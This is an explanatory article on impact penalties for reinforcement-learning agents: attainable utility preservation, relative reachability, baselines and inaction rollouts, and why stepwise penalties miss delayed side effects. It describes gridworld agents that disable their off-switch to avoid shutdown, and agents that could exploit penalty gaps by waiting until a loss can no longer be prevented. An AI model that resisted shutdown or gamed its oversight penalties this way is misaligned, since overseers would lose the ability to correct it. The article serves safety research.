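# Delayed side effects that impact penalties with short evaluation horizons fail to count

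## What does an impact penalty measure, and how far ahead does it look?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by collecting reward, a number assigned to each step by a formula its designers wrote. An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from this reward in proportion to how much an action changes what the agent could still achieve in its environment. Researchers have worked on such penalties since about 2017, hoping to keep agents from damaging things that the designers didn't think to include in the formula. If the calculation covers only a few steps after an action, an agent can receive little or no penalty for starting something that causes harm after those steps.

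### The side-effects problem

The usual example is a robot that has to cross a room with a vase standing on the shortest path. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching the far side, it has no reason to walk around the vase. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher behind several of the measures below, described a side effect on the AI risk podcast AXRP as an impact on the environment that the agent's objective does not require. But some objectives do require irreversible impacts. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette even if the designer wanted one. A penalty is more flexible because it can outweigh the few steps saved by walking through the vase and still leave the omelette worth making.

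A designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase to the reward, but the list of other things to leave alone has no end. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, connect this difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state everything that an action does not change. In practice, designers patch the reward one bad behaviour at a time, which deals only with behaviour they have foreseen or already seen.

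Patching a reward function also doesn't undo damage the agent has already done. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) describe a factory robot with a slightly wrong reward function that breaks an expensive machine. The designers can quickly correct the reward function, but the machine stays broken. They propose that the agent preserve its ability to pursue a wide range of goals, in the hope that the goal the designers intended will be among them.

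### States, actions and values

The papers all describe the environment as a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state (where the robot stands, whether the vase is whole), the agent picks an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. One available action is the no-op, which does nothing for one time step. Krakovna and her co-authors treat the no-op as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Such an action is easy to set up in a gridworld, a small board of squares on which researchers test agents. Krakovna conceded on AXRP that it is much less clear what "doing nothing" means outside a gridworld.

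Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A reward that arrives after a delay of $k$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the highest expected discounted reward that the agent could collect from there. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible.

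Suppose a robot stands in a corridor two steps from a storeroom, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and a reward function gives a reward of 1 the first time the robot enters the storeroom. If the robot sets off now, it gets the reward on its second move, so stepping toward the storeroom has a Q-value of 0.9. The no-op delays the reward by one move and has a Q-value of 0.81. Stepping away delays it by two moves and has a Q-value of 0.729. Permanently locking the storeroom door has a Q-value of 0.

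### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, turns such differences into a penalty. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which the agent is not asked to pursue and which serve only to measure whether its options have changed. The highest expected discounted reward that the agent could still collect for one of them is its attainable utility for that function. Turner and colleagues add up how far an action shifts these figures compared with the no-op, written $\varnothing$:

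$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i}\left|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

Q-values have no natural unit, so they divide the sum by the agent's total attainable utility under the no-op, $\text{Scale}(s)=\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$. The agent then maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}=R-\lambda\cdot\frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}$$

where $R$ is the reward for the actual task, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and every term refers to the current state and the action under consideration. With the storeroom reward as the only auxiliary function, the corridor gives these numbers:

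| Action | Q-value at γ = 0.9 | Difference from no-op | Penalty after scaling | Scaled penalty at γ = 0.996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step toward the storeroom | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.004 |
| No-op | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step away | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Lock the door for good | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |

The last column uses the default discount factor from *Conservative Agency*. A low $\gamma$ gives ordinary walking a large penalty, because the auxiliary values then depend heavily on where the agent stands. A $\gamma$ close to 1 nearly removes that penalty and leaves the penalty for the locked door unchanged. In that paper's crate-pushing gridworld, the best setting was about 0.996. At values closer to 1, the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values and did worse.

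Because the formula takes an absolute value, it penalizes the agent for gaining options as well as for losing them. This matters for shutdown. If doing nothing leads to the agent being switched off, then disabling the off-switch raises its attainable utility for almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that increase. In tests, the variant of AUP that penalized only losses did disable the switch. The drawback, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, is that penalizing every difference also discourages changes people would welcome.

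Surprisingly, the auxiliary functions need little resemblance to anything a person cares about. The experiments drew 30 of them at random, and five were enough. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later needed only one random function in larger simulated worlds. They favour the explanation that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals mostly rise and fall together. For example, an agent that has wedged a crate into a corner, or has been switched off, is worse placed to achieve nearly all of them.

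Choosing $\lambda$ is harder. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, which reduced all attainable utility to zero. The net reward for finishing was therefore $1-\lambda$, and an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished. The natural remedy is to start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does something useful, but *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) warns that the workable range can be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from idle to unsafe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP but replaces the fixed $\lambda$ with a weight that adjusts during operation, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

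### Relative reachability and the future-task reward

Relative reachability counts states instead of rewards. Let $R(x;y)$ stand for how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$: 1 if it is already there, and a discount factor raised to the number of steps if it has to travel. Without discounting, $R$ reduces to the probability of getting there at all. The penalty compares the agent's current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$ and averages the losses over all states $s$:

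$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Suppose the vase is intact in half of all states and the agent can reach every state from the baseline. Breaking the vase makes that half unreachable, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.5. The maximum applies to each state separately, so gaining access to other states cannot offset the loss. If the agent could mend the vase, the discounted penalty would still be above zero because the repair takes time.

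The averaging fixes a flaw in an older measure, which considered only whether the agent could return to its starting state. That measure reaches its maximum at the first irreversible action, so breaking one vase is penalized as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld where the agent has to push a box out of its way, either aside or into a corner where it is stuck for good. The agent can't restore the exact starting state after either push, so both received the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter but worse route of pushing the box into the corner. Relative reachability and AUP both led it to push the box aside. Under mild conditions, AUP also measures reachability if it has one auxiliary function per state that gives a reward of 1 for being in that state.

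In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus, the future-task reward, based on how well the agent could carry out a randomly chosen later task from the state in which it leaves the world. The agent earns the bonus only if a reference agent that has done nothing so far could also complete the task. In deterministic environments, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

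None of these quantities measures harm. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller will pick the reaction that releases the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would release a larger amount of harmless waste. On AXRP, Krakovna agreed that a measure with no information about human preferences probably couldn't be useful. She thought preferences could enter through the weights on different options, or through the way the agent represents the world.

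### Compared with what?

Relative reachability needs a baseline state, and AUP has one built in because it compares each action with the no-op. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out in its review of this literature, the baseline is used to measure change, not to set a standard of good performance. Three baselines have been used, and two small gridworlds with conveyor belts show how they differ.

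The simplest baseline is the starting state. In one test, the agent is in a sushi restaurant where a belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Compared with the starting state, eaten sushi counts as a loss of options, so the agent knocks the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. This is called interference, which means stopping a change that the agent did not cause, only because the change would raise the measured impact. With this baseline, relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure both scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour.

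The initial inaction baseline replaces the starting state with the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing since the episode began. In that state the customer has eaten the sushi too, so the agent has nothing to prevent. The trouble comes with a vase on the belt. Here the agent earns 50 for taking the vase off before it falls and breaks. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would be in pieces, which means that the intact vase now counts as a deviation, and the agent goes on paying for it at every remaining step. It does better to collect the reward and then put the vase back. Researchers call this offsetting, undoing one's own earlier effect in order to bring the world back to the baseline, and discounted relative reachability scored 0 here as well. (Without discounting, and with a charge for losses only, it escaped: the agent can always put the vase back, so lifting it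 off costs nothing and leaves nothing to undo.)

These are toy worlds, built to make any bad incentive easy to see. The zeros are still informative, because a badly chosen penalty weight does not explain them. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty in each environment and kept the best.

The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, compares the result of the agent's last action with what would have happened had it done nothing instead. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early blog post setting out AUP, penalizes actions one at a time for the same reason. The agent receives no penalty when the customer eats the sushi, because doing nothing for one more step would not have saved it.

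In *Conservative Agency*, the full version of AUP, with the stepwise baseline, was the only agent to get the best outcome in all five test environments. With the starting state as baseline, the agent blocked a pallet on its way to a worker, and with the initial inaction baseline, it put the rescued vase back on the belt. Relative reachability also came to use the stepwise baseline, which became the usual choice. However, the stepwise baseline registers delayed effects only with inaction rollouts, which simulate what follows if the agent does nothing from then on. Krakovna herself later came to oppose this baseline.

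### Three meanings of "horizon"

How far ahead a penalty looks can be measured in several ways. One is the rollout length, which is the number of steps the penalty simulates before it compares anything. The plain AUP formula has no rollout and makes the comparison immediately after the agent acts or waits for a single step. Another measure is the discount factor, which determines how much a distant reward adds to each of the values being compared. A third is the end of the episode, or of whatever accounting period the designers use.

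*Conservative Agency* has all of these in one experiment, with very different settings. The simulations behind the penalty ran to time step 9, and episodes lasted at most 20 steps. The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.996, so a reward nine steps away keeps 96% of its weight and one 20 steps away keeps 92%. The weight takes about 173 steps to fall by half. Discounting therefore changed very little within an episode, but the simulations stopped before the midpoint of a 20-step episode.

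How far ahead a penalty looks is easy to confuse with when the task ends, partly because one parameter can represent both. In the future-task paper, the discount factor $\gamma$ is also the probability that the current task continues for another step, so a discount factor of 0.99 means the task lasts 100 steps on average. *Towards a New Impact Measure* separates the penalty's horizon from the end of its accounting period. It computes attainable utility over a fixed number of steps and separately defines an epoch, much longer than the time over which the agent should plan, after which the accounting restarts.

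Lengthening one of these horizons does not lengthen the others. With $\gamma$ at 0.996, each Q-value in the plain AUP formula includes rewards hundreds of steps away. But the two courses of action being compared differ by only one move, and later events affect the penalty only through the auxiliary reward the agent could earn by acting optimally for it after that move.

### Proof instead of a penalty

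A separate line of research tries to prove in advance that a system will stay within limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building systems around a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which certifies that the system meets the specification according to the model. The certificate covers only what the specification states. If the specification concerns collisions during the first $n$ steps, the proof does not cover vases or anything after step $n$.

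*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this approach, but getting the specification right is hard. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas and Nowroozi (2026) call specification the bottleneck for agents built on language models. On one benchmark they cite, 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the correct meaning.

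## How does a delayed loss of options escape the penalty?

The plain AUP formula compares an action with the no-op after a single move, but it can still register damage that comes much later because attainable utility adds up future rewards. A delayed loss escapes the penalty when the agent could still prevent it but is not going to. Attainable utility includes anything the agent could still do to prevent the loss, whether or not it has a reason to do so.

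### A fall that nobody can stop

Take a single auxiliary reward function that pays 1 for every step on which a certain vase is intact, and let $\gamma$ be 0.996. If the vase stays intact forever, the discounted rewards add up to

$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}=250$$

Suppose the agent drops the vase from a high balcony at step 0. The vase breaks at step 5, and nobody can catch it. The function gives reward for steps 0 to 4 and then stops, for a total of 4.96. If the agent had done nothing, the total would have been 250. The penalty is about 245, and the agent incurs it on the step when it lets go, while the vase is still whole.

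An unstoppable loss $k$ steps away produces a penalty of $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. Discounting shrinks this penalty slowly, so a vase that takes 1,000 steps to land still produces a penalty of about 4.5. Very slow damage can produce a penalty too small to matter, but a designer can counter that by raising $\gamma$.

In the future-task paper, Krakovna and colleagues use a vase dropped from a high-rise to explain why the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. By the time the vase hits the ground, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase, so the comparison finds no difference. This is correct for the landing, but a penalty on attainable utility has already registered the loss when the vase was released, provided the agent's value estimates are accurate. The same is true of relative reachability, because once the vase is falling, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase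 is on the balcony. Their explanation fits a measure that tracks only visible changes to objects, or a fall that the agent could still interrupt.

### A vase on a belt

In this version, a conveyor belt replaces the drop. The agent earns its task reward for clearing a table, and at step 0 it moves the vase from the table to the belt. If the vase stays there, it falls off the end and breaks at step 5. The agent stands next to the belt and can take the vase off at any step up to the point of no return (the last step at which it can prevent the loss), which is step 4. The agent gets no reward for saving the vase, so it leaves the vase on the belt.

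| Step | What the agent does | Attainable utility before it acts | Q-value of its action | Q-value of the no-op | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Puts the vase on the belt | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | Nothing | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| 4 | Nothing | 250 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Nothing; the vase is broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At step 0, putting the vase on the belt has a Q-value of 250, because an agent maximizing the auxiliary reward would take the vase off again. Leaving it on the table is also worth 250, so the penalty is 0. At steps 1 to 4 the agent does nothing, and the formula compares the no-op with itself, so the penalty is 0 again. This holds even at step 4, when the no-op is worth only 1, the reward for the last step on which the vase is whole. The penalties therefore add up to 0, although attainable utility falls from 250 to 0 over the episode.

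A larger penalty weight $\lambda$ does not help, because the penalty it multiplies is zero. A different discount factor $\gamma$ does not help either, because it changes the 250 on both sides of the comparison by the same amount. With the dropped vase, by contrast, a $\gamma$ closer to 1 brings the penalty closer to the full loss.

The agent incurs no penalty for rescuing the vase at steps 1 to 3, because the vase is worth 250 whether or not the agent acts. At step 4, taking it off is worth 250 and the no-op is worth 1. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, so the rescue incurs a penalty of 249. Scaling makes this worse, because the formula divides by the value of the no-op, which has dropped to 1. An agent that waits until the last moment therefore gets a very large penalty for saving the vase and none for letting it break. A version that penalizes only losses would remove the penalty for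 the rescue, but breaking the vase would still go unpenalized.

While the vase travels, the agent can do anything that leaves the vase no worse off than a no-op would. If it walks away at step 2 and can't get back by step 4, walking has a Q-value of about 3, for the three steps on which the vase is still whole. The no-op keeps its value of 250, so the penalty is 247. At step 4 the agent can leave without penalty, since the vase will break whether it walks or waits. To clear the table with little penalty, the agent should therefore stay beside the belt until it is too late to save the vase, and then leave.

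This limits the gap somewhat. An agent that leaves right away may be penalized as it goes, even though it received no penalty for putting the vase on the belt. But a designer can't rely on that, because an agent trained to maximize reward minus penalty will wait if waiting lowers its total by less than the penalty would.

### Why the no-op is free

The belt example is a case of a simple identity. Suppose the agent takes some action $a_0$ and then does nothing at every later step. Adding up the unscaled penalties gives

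$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\text{Penalty}(s_t,a_t)=\text{Penalty}(s_0,a_0)+\sum_{t\ge 1}\sum_i\left|Q_{R_i}(s_t,\varnothing)-Q_{R_i}(s_t,\varnothing)\right|=\text{Penalty}(s_0,a_0)$$

Every term after the first is zero, whatever happens to the world in the meantime. The whole penalty is that of the first action.

The first comparison, at step 1, is between a state with the vase on the belt and one with the vase still on the table. The attainable utility $V^*(s)$ is 250 in both. The states differ in $V^{\varnothing}(s)$, the value under the auxiliary reward function if the agent did nothing from then on, which is about 4 with the vase on the belt and 250 with it on the table. The AUP formula uses only $V^*$, so it assigns both states the same value. Inaction rollouts are meant to capture the difference in $V^{\varnothing}$.

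Lindner and colleagues describe the problem a little differently. They write that the stepwise baseline ignores everything the agent did before its last action, so the measure of deviation has to account for future effects. Attainable utility does account for the future, but the wrong one, in which the agent works for the auxiliary reward instead of its actual task.

Most real cases probably lie between the balcony and the belt. Suppose the best possible rescue succeeds nine times in ten. Putting the vase on the belt is then worth 0.9 × 250 plus 0.1 × 4.96, or about 225.5, and the penalty is 24.5. This penalty covers only the one time in ten when even the agent's best effort would fail, although the agent will not attempt the rescue.

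AUP also judges each auxiliary function separately, as if the agent had nothing else to do. For example, a button might start two belts at opposite ends of a room, each carrying a vase that will break five steps later unless the agent reaches it. The agent has time to reach only one. A function that rewards saving the left vase keeps its value of 250 because the agent could run left, and a function for the right vase keeps its value because the agent could run right instead. With only these two functions, pressing the button incurs no penalty, though at least one vase is certain to break. A third function that gives reward only while both vases are intact would drop to about 5 and produce a penalty of about 245. Relative reachability covers this case without extra work by the designer because it counts whole states, including the one with both vases intact.

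Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline has the same gap as AUP when there is a single vase on a single belt. While the vase is on the belt, the agent can still reach every state in which the vase stands on the table, so the penalty without discounting is zero. With $\gamma$ at 0.996, each extra step needed to fetch the vase lowers the reachability of a state by at most 0.004. If the vase is intact in half of all states, the loss when it breaks is 0.5, but the penalty doesn't count this loss because the vase is also broken in the baseline state by then.

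A stepwise penalty depends only on the current state and the chosen action. If it closed the gap by penalizing the no-op at step 4, when the agent gives up the last chance of a rescue, it would apply the same penalty when somebody else had put the vase on the belt, unless the state recorded who put it there. The agent would then have a reason to save every vase within reach, and to take the sushi off its belt before the customer could eat it. Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline partly because it guarantees that not acting incurs zero penalty. That guarantee protects against interference, but it also means that the last step in the belt example isn't penalized. A stepwise penalty therefore has to count the loss of the vase when the agent puts it on the belt, because counting it later would penalize bystanders too.

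### The off-switch example

*Conservative Agency* illustrates the problem with an agent that is about to shut down. The only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is running. Unless the agent chooses "disable" within the first two steps, it shuts down for good. The roles are reversed in this example, since doing nothing leads to the loss and the agent's action prevents it. Because AUP penalizes gains, disabling the switch should be penalized by $1/(1-\gamma)$, the difference between running forever and not running at all. At $\gamma=0.996$ that is 250.

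A one-step comparison produces far less. An agent that does nothing at step 1 can still disable the switch at step 2, and the attainable utility of the no-op assumes that it will. Turner and colleagues give these values:

$$Q(s_1,\text{disable})=\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\qquad Q(s_1,\varnothing)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The difference is exactly 1, or 250 against 249 at their default discount factor.

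However, the 1 does not follow from the definitions in the paper. Their learning rule adds the reward for the current state and action to the discounted value of the next state. The agent is running at step 1 whichever action it picks, so it earns 1 in both cases. At step 2 it is still running in both cases and can still secure a value of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Both Q-values are therefore

$$1+\gamma\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

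and the penalty is 0. Paying the reward for the state the agent enters, instead of the state it is in, gives 0 as well, because the agent is running at step 2 either way.

A penalty of 1 requires the no-op at step 1 to yield a reward of 0 and "disable" to yield 1. This would happen if the auxiliary function rewarded the agent for having the switch disabled, starting from the step on which the agent disables it. Waiting would then delay every reward by one step and multiply their total value by $\gamma$. But the function in the example rewards the agent for not being shut down. The figures nevertheless reappear unchanged in Turner's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*.

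The slip does not harm the argument. If anything, a penalty of 0 in place of 250 supports it more strongly than a penalty of 1 would. The penalty also depends heavily on timing. Step 2 is the agent's last chance to disable the switch, and the no-op is then worth only the 1 it earns before shutdown, so disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 249. An agent that gains from staying on can avoid nearly all of this penalty by disabling the switch one step earlier.

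### The Correction gridworld

Turner and colleagues turned this situation into one of their five test environments, called Correction. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and it disables the off-switch by touching it. If it does not disable the switch within two steps, the episode ends. A yellow indicator appears one step before shutdown and turns red at shutdown. The agent cannot both leave the switch alone and reach its goal, so the best outcome is to accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. If the agent disables the switch, the researchers subtract 2 from its score, a deduction the agent never observes. Disabling the switch and finishing the task therefore scores −1, and accepting shutdown scores 0.

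Model-free AUP learns its Q-values by trial and error and has no model of the environment for simulating what follows an action. In each trial, it trained for 6,000 episodes, the first 4,000 with random exploration, and then applied the plain one-step formula. It disabled the switch unless $\lambda$ was above 1, and Turner and colleagues attribute this failure to the delayed-effects problem.

That threshold shouldn't be read as a cure, because the higher weight most likely works by making the task worthless rather than by deterring the agent from disabling the switch. Finishing a task in these gridworlds nets only $1-\lambda$, which is 0.33 at the default $\lambda$ of 0.67. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent loses by finishing, so it has no reason to reach the goal and therefore no reason to disable the switch.

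A second failure in the same experiment supports the diagnosis. Turner and colleagues also tested a version of AUP that compares the agent's attainable utility with that of the starting state. This version could simulate the environment up to step 9 after an action, but it still disabled the switch unless $\lambda$ was above 1. The agent can still prevent its shutdown at the start of the episode, so the starting state's attainable utility already includes what the agent could achieve with the switch disabled. Disabling the switch therefore changes attainable utility only slightly from this baseline, even when the action's later consequences are simulated. The full version of AUP, which also simulates doing nothing to compute the baseline, passed.

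### How researchers came to the problem

The first version of relative reachability did not have this gap. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) used the initial inaction baseline. Under that baseline, a vase that the agent puts on a belt counts as a loss from the moment it breaks, because without the agent it would still be on the table. No forecast is needed, as long as the agent is still collecting rewards and penalties when the vase breaks. The stepwise baseline later removed the incentive for offsetting but introduced the gap.

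In 2018 Krakovna also reversed the paper's conveyor-belt example, so that the agent puts the vase on the belt. Turner had proposed an impact measure based on a whitelist of changes to objects that the agent may cause without penalty, and had suggested comparing action with inaction one step at a time. Krakovna objected in a comment that this comparison would miss any delayed change that an action sets in motion. By the time the change happens, it would happen even if the agent did nothing. If the agent puts a vase on a belt and the vase breaks a few steps later, the agent is penalized only if the whitelist doesn't allow moving a vase from beside the belt onto it.

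She explained that forbidding that move is not a general solution. In a vase factory, the belt may carry the vase to the next stage of production, and putting it there is the agent's job. Whoever writes the list would have to know where each belt leads. She also saw that an agent could gain by routing its impact through permitted changes whose later effects are hard to predict, so it might exploit the gap on purpose.

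Turner agreed that the objection held for the proposal as he had written it. He said he had meant both simulations, with and without the agent's action, to run indefinitely, and he added a clarification to the post. He accepted that modelling such remote effects was demanding, but his aim had been to find a solution that ignored limits on computation and see what it achieved.

Krakovna's original objection was broader than the problem AUP has. A whitelist that checks object changes one step at a time ignores future effects, so it would miss a vase falling from a balcony as well as a vase on a belt. Turner switched from measuring changes in objects to measuring changes in attainable utility, which solved the balcony case but not the belt case.

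Turner seems to have been aware of this when he published AUP later that year. The full proposal, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, measures attainable utility at the end of the agent's plan to capture impact over time. The simpler agent in his experiments, which learned a table of Q-values, could compare only a single step of waiting. Turner noted that limitation in two gridworlds. In Beware of Dog, the agent has to reach its goal without running over a dog that crosses its path. In Survival Incentive, which later became Correction, the agent must disable an off-switch within two turns to keep running. So the failure that *Conservative Agency* explained a year later was already present in the first experiments with AUP.

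Later papers have treated delayed effects as a known problem for the stepwise approach. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, lists as an open issue how to choose a window long enough to include an action's delayed impacts. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, in a side-effect penalty based on the values of imagined situations, for the same reasons that Turner and colleagues gave in 2019.

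## How do inaction rollouts work, and what have experiments shown?

The plain AUP formula values a vase on the belt at 250 because the agent could still take it off. An inaction rollout assumes that the agent won't intervene for some number of steps. The penalty calculation runs two simulations from the current state. The agent takes the action under consideration in one and the no-op in the other, then does nothing for the remaining steps in both. The calculation then compares attainable utility at the end of the two simulations. If the action was to put the vase on the belt, the first simulation can end with a broken vase, while the second ends with the vase intact on the table.

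Let $s^a_k$ stand for the state $k$ steps after the decision if the agent takes action $a$ and then waits, and $s^{\varnothing}_k$ for the state at the same step if it has waited all along. The penalty is

$$\text{Penalty}_k(s,a)=\sum_i\left|V^*_{R_i}(s^a_k)-V^*_{R_i}(s^{\varnothing}_k)\right|$$

where $V^*$ is attainable utility. The first move counts as one of the $k$ steps, so $k=1$ comes to almost the same thing as the plain formula.

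The vase on the belt breaks at step 5. For $k$ from 1 to 4, both states have a value of 250 and the penalty is 0. From $k=5$ on, the state with the broken vase has a value of 0 and the penalty is 250. The agent incurs this penalty at step 0, when it puts the vase on the belt, so a stepwise penalty has to count the loss then. Standing idle at steps 1 to 4 still incurs no penalty, because both simulations begin with the no-op and are therefore identical. For the same reason, an agent incurs no penalty for watching the customer's sushi travel down its belt.

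Rollouts also penalize the side effects in the other examples that the one-step comparison missed. If a button starts two belts and the agent can reach only one of the vases, a simulated agent that does nothing saves neither, and each auxiliary function contributes 250. If the agent could rescue a vase nine times in ten, the penalty is 250 instead of 24.5. In the off-switch example, the penalty rises from 0 to 250 because the agent that disables the switch at step 1 is still running at the end of the wait, while the agent that did nothing has been off since step 3 at the latest.

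A rollout delays the optimistic assumption but doesn't remove it. The agent is idle only during the wait, and $V^*$ at the end still represents the best the agent could do from there. If the belt were longer and the vase broke at step 12, a comparison at step 9 would give 0, because the agent could still walk over and pick up the vase.

### Choosing the moment to compare

*Towards a New Impact Measure* ties the length of the wait to the agent's plan. Turner's example is a plan with three steps: open a door, walk across the room, sit down. To find the penalty for opening the door, the agent compares "open, wait, wait" with "wait, wait, wait". For walking, it compares "open, walk, wait" with "open, wait, wait". For sitting down, it compares the whole plan with "open, walk, wait". The wait gets shorter with each step, and no wait follows the last action. Since the agent plans up to the end of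 a long epoch, its early actions are still followed by a long wait.

This proposal adds a second comparison immediately after the action and sets the agent's penalty to the larger of the two results. Turner includes the early comparison because some impacts fade. An agent might briefly improve its own abilities and return to normal by the end of the wait, in which case the later comparison would show no impact. Using only the larger result could leave out some impact measured by the smaller one, but their sum is at most twice the larger, and Turner notes that a halving corrects for this.

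He also saw a benefit for switching the agent off. The long-term penalty already includes the impact that would follow if the agent stopped after a given action and stayed idle for the rest of the plan. Shutting the agent down partway through the plan has much the same result, so it should not cause more impact than the penalty already includes.

A year later, Turner and colleagues simplified this to a single comparison at one later step. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this is easy to compute but leaves out every delayed effect after that step. It also leaves out effects that are over by then, an omission the 2018 version was designed to prevent.

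### Adding up all later steps

Krakovna and colleagues avoid choosing a step. They follow the rollout without end and take a discounted sum of what they find along the way. Write $I(s)$ for the state that follows $s$ after one no-op, and $I^k(s)$ for the state after $k$ of them. The rollout value of a state is

$$RV(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,V(I^k(s))$$

$V$ is the attainable utility for one of the auxiliary functions in AUP, and the ease of reaching one particular state in relative reachability. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ add up to 1, so $RV$ is a weighted average of the values the agent would have at each step if it kept waiting. The penalty compares the rollout value of the state after the action with that of the baseline state.

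Nobody has to simulate infinitely many steps to compute this. Splitting off the first term of the sum gives

$$RV(s)=(1-\gamma)V(s)+\gamma\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^j\,V\big(I^j(I(s))\big)\right]$$

and the expression in square brackets is the rollout value of the next state. Therefore

$$RV(s)=(1-\gamma)V(s)+\gamma\,RV(I(s))$$

On the belt, with $\gamma$ at 0.996, the calculation is easiest to do backwards from the last step. A broken vase stays broken, so its rollout value is 0. At step 4 the vase is whole and about to fall, which gives 0.004 × 250 = 1. The value is 1 + 0.996 × 1 = 1.996 at step 3, 2.988 at step 2 and 3.976 at step 1. The rollout value for the vase on the table is 250, so putting it on the belt incurs a penalty of about 246. In this example, 3.976 also equals $V^{\varnothing}$, the discounted auxiliary reward an agent would receive by doing nothing from step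 1 on, which the plain formula leaves out.

The paper prints a different recursion, $RV(s)=(1-\gamma)(V(s)+\gamma RV(I(s)))$, which applies the factor $1-\gamma$ to both terms and does not follow from the definition. If nothing changes while the agent waits, the rollout value should equal the ordinary value, which is 250 for the vase on the table, but the printed formula gives about 1. It also multiplies each later step by 0.004 instead of 0.996, so the penalty for the vase on the belt would be less than a billionth. The companion formula for unreachability, the older measure that considers only whether the agent can return to the baseline state, has the same misplaced factor and also has $R$ where $1-R$ belongs. These look like typesetting errors, since the definitions printed just above them are sound, but code that copied the recursion would still fail to count the delayed side effects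 that rollouts are meant to capture.

### What each version counts

With the discounted sum, a preventable loss that appears $m$ steps into the rollout gives a penalty of $250\gamma^m$. The sum starts from the state at step 1, so $m = 4$ for a vase that breaks at step 5. The table applies the three versions and the one-step comparison to belts of different lengths, assuming for the 2018 version that the plan ends at step 20. The last row covers a temporary effect, in which the agent's action puts out a lamp for steps 1 to 4 and the lamp then comes back on by itself. The auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the lamp is lit.

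| Effect | Comparison at step 1 | Comparison at step 9 | Larger of steps 1 and 20 | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase breaks at step 5 | 0 | 250 | 250 | 246 |
| Vase breaks at step 15 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 236 |
| Vase breaks at step 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Lamp is out for steps 1 to 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.04 |

The sum's advantage over any single comparison is that it never gives exactly zero for the vase. But 4.6 is under 2% of 250, and a modest task reward could outweigh it. A single comparison doesn't discount for delay, so one made at step 1,000 would count the full 250 for a vase that breaks at that step and nothing for one that breaks a step later.

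A designer can raise $\gamma$ to give late losses more weight in the sum. Keeping half the penalty for a loss 1,000 steps into the rollout requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.9993. Because the weights must add up to 1, the extra weight comes from the early steps. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.996 to 0.9993 cuts the first ten steps' share of the total from 3.9% to 0.7%. An effect like the lamp's, which was already close to vanishing, then counts for even less. Taking the larger of an early and a late figure avoids this problem, but someone has to decide how late to take the second figure.

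### The AUP gridworlds

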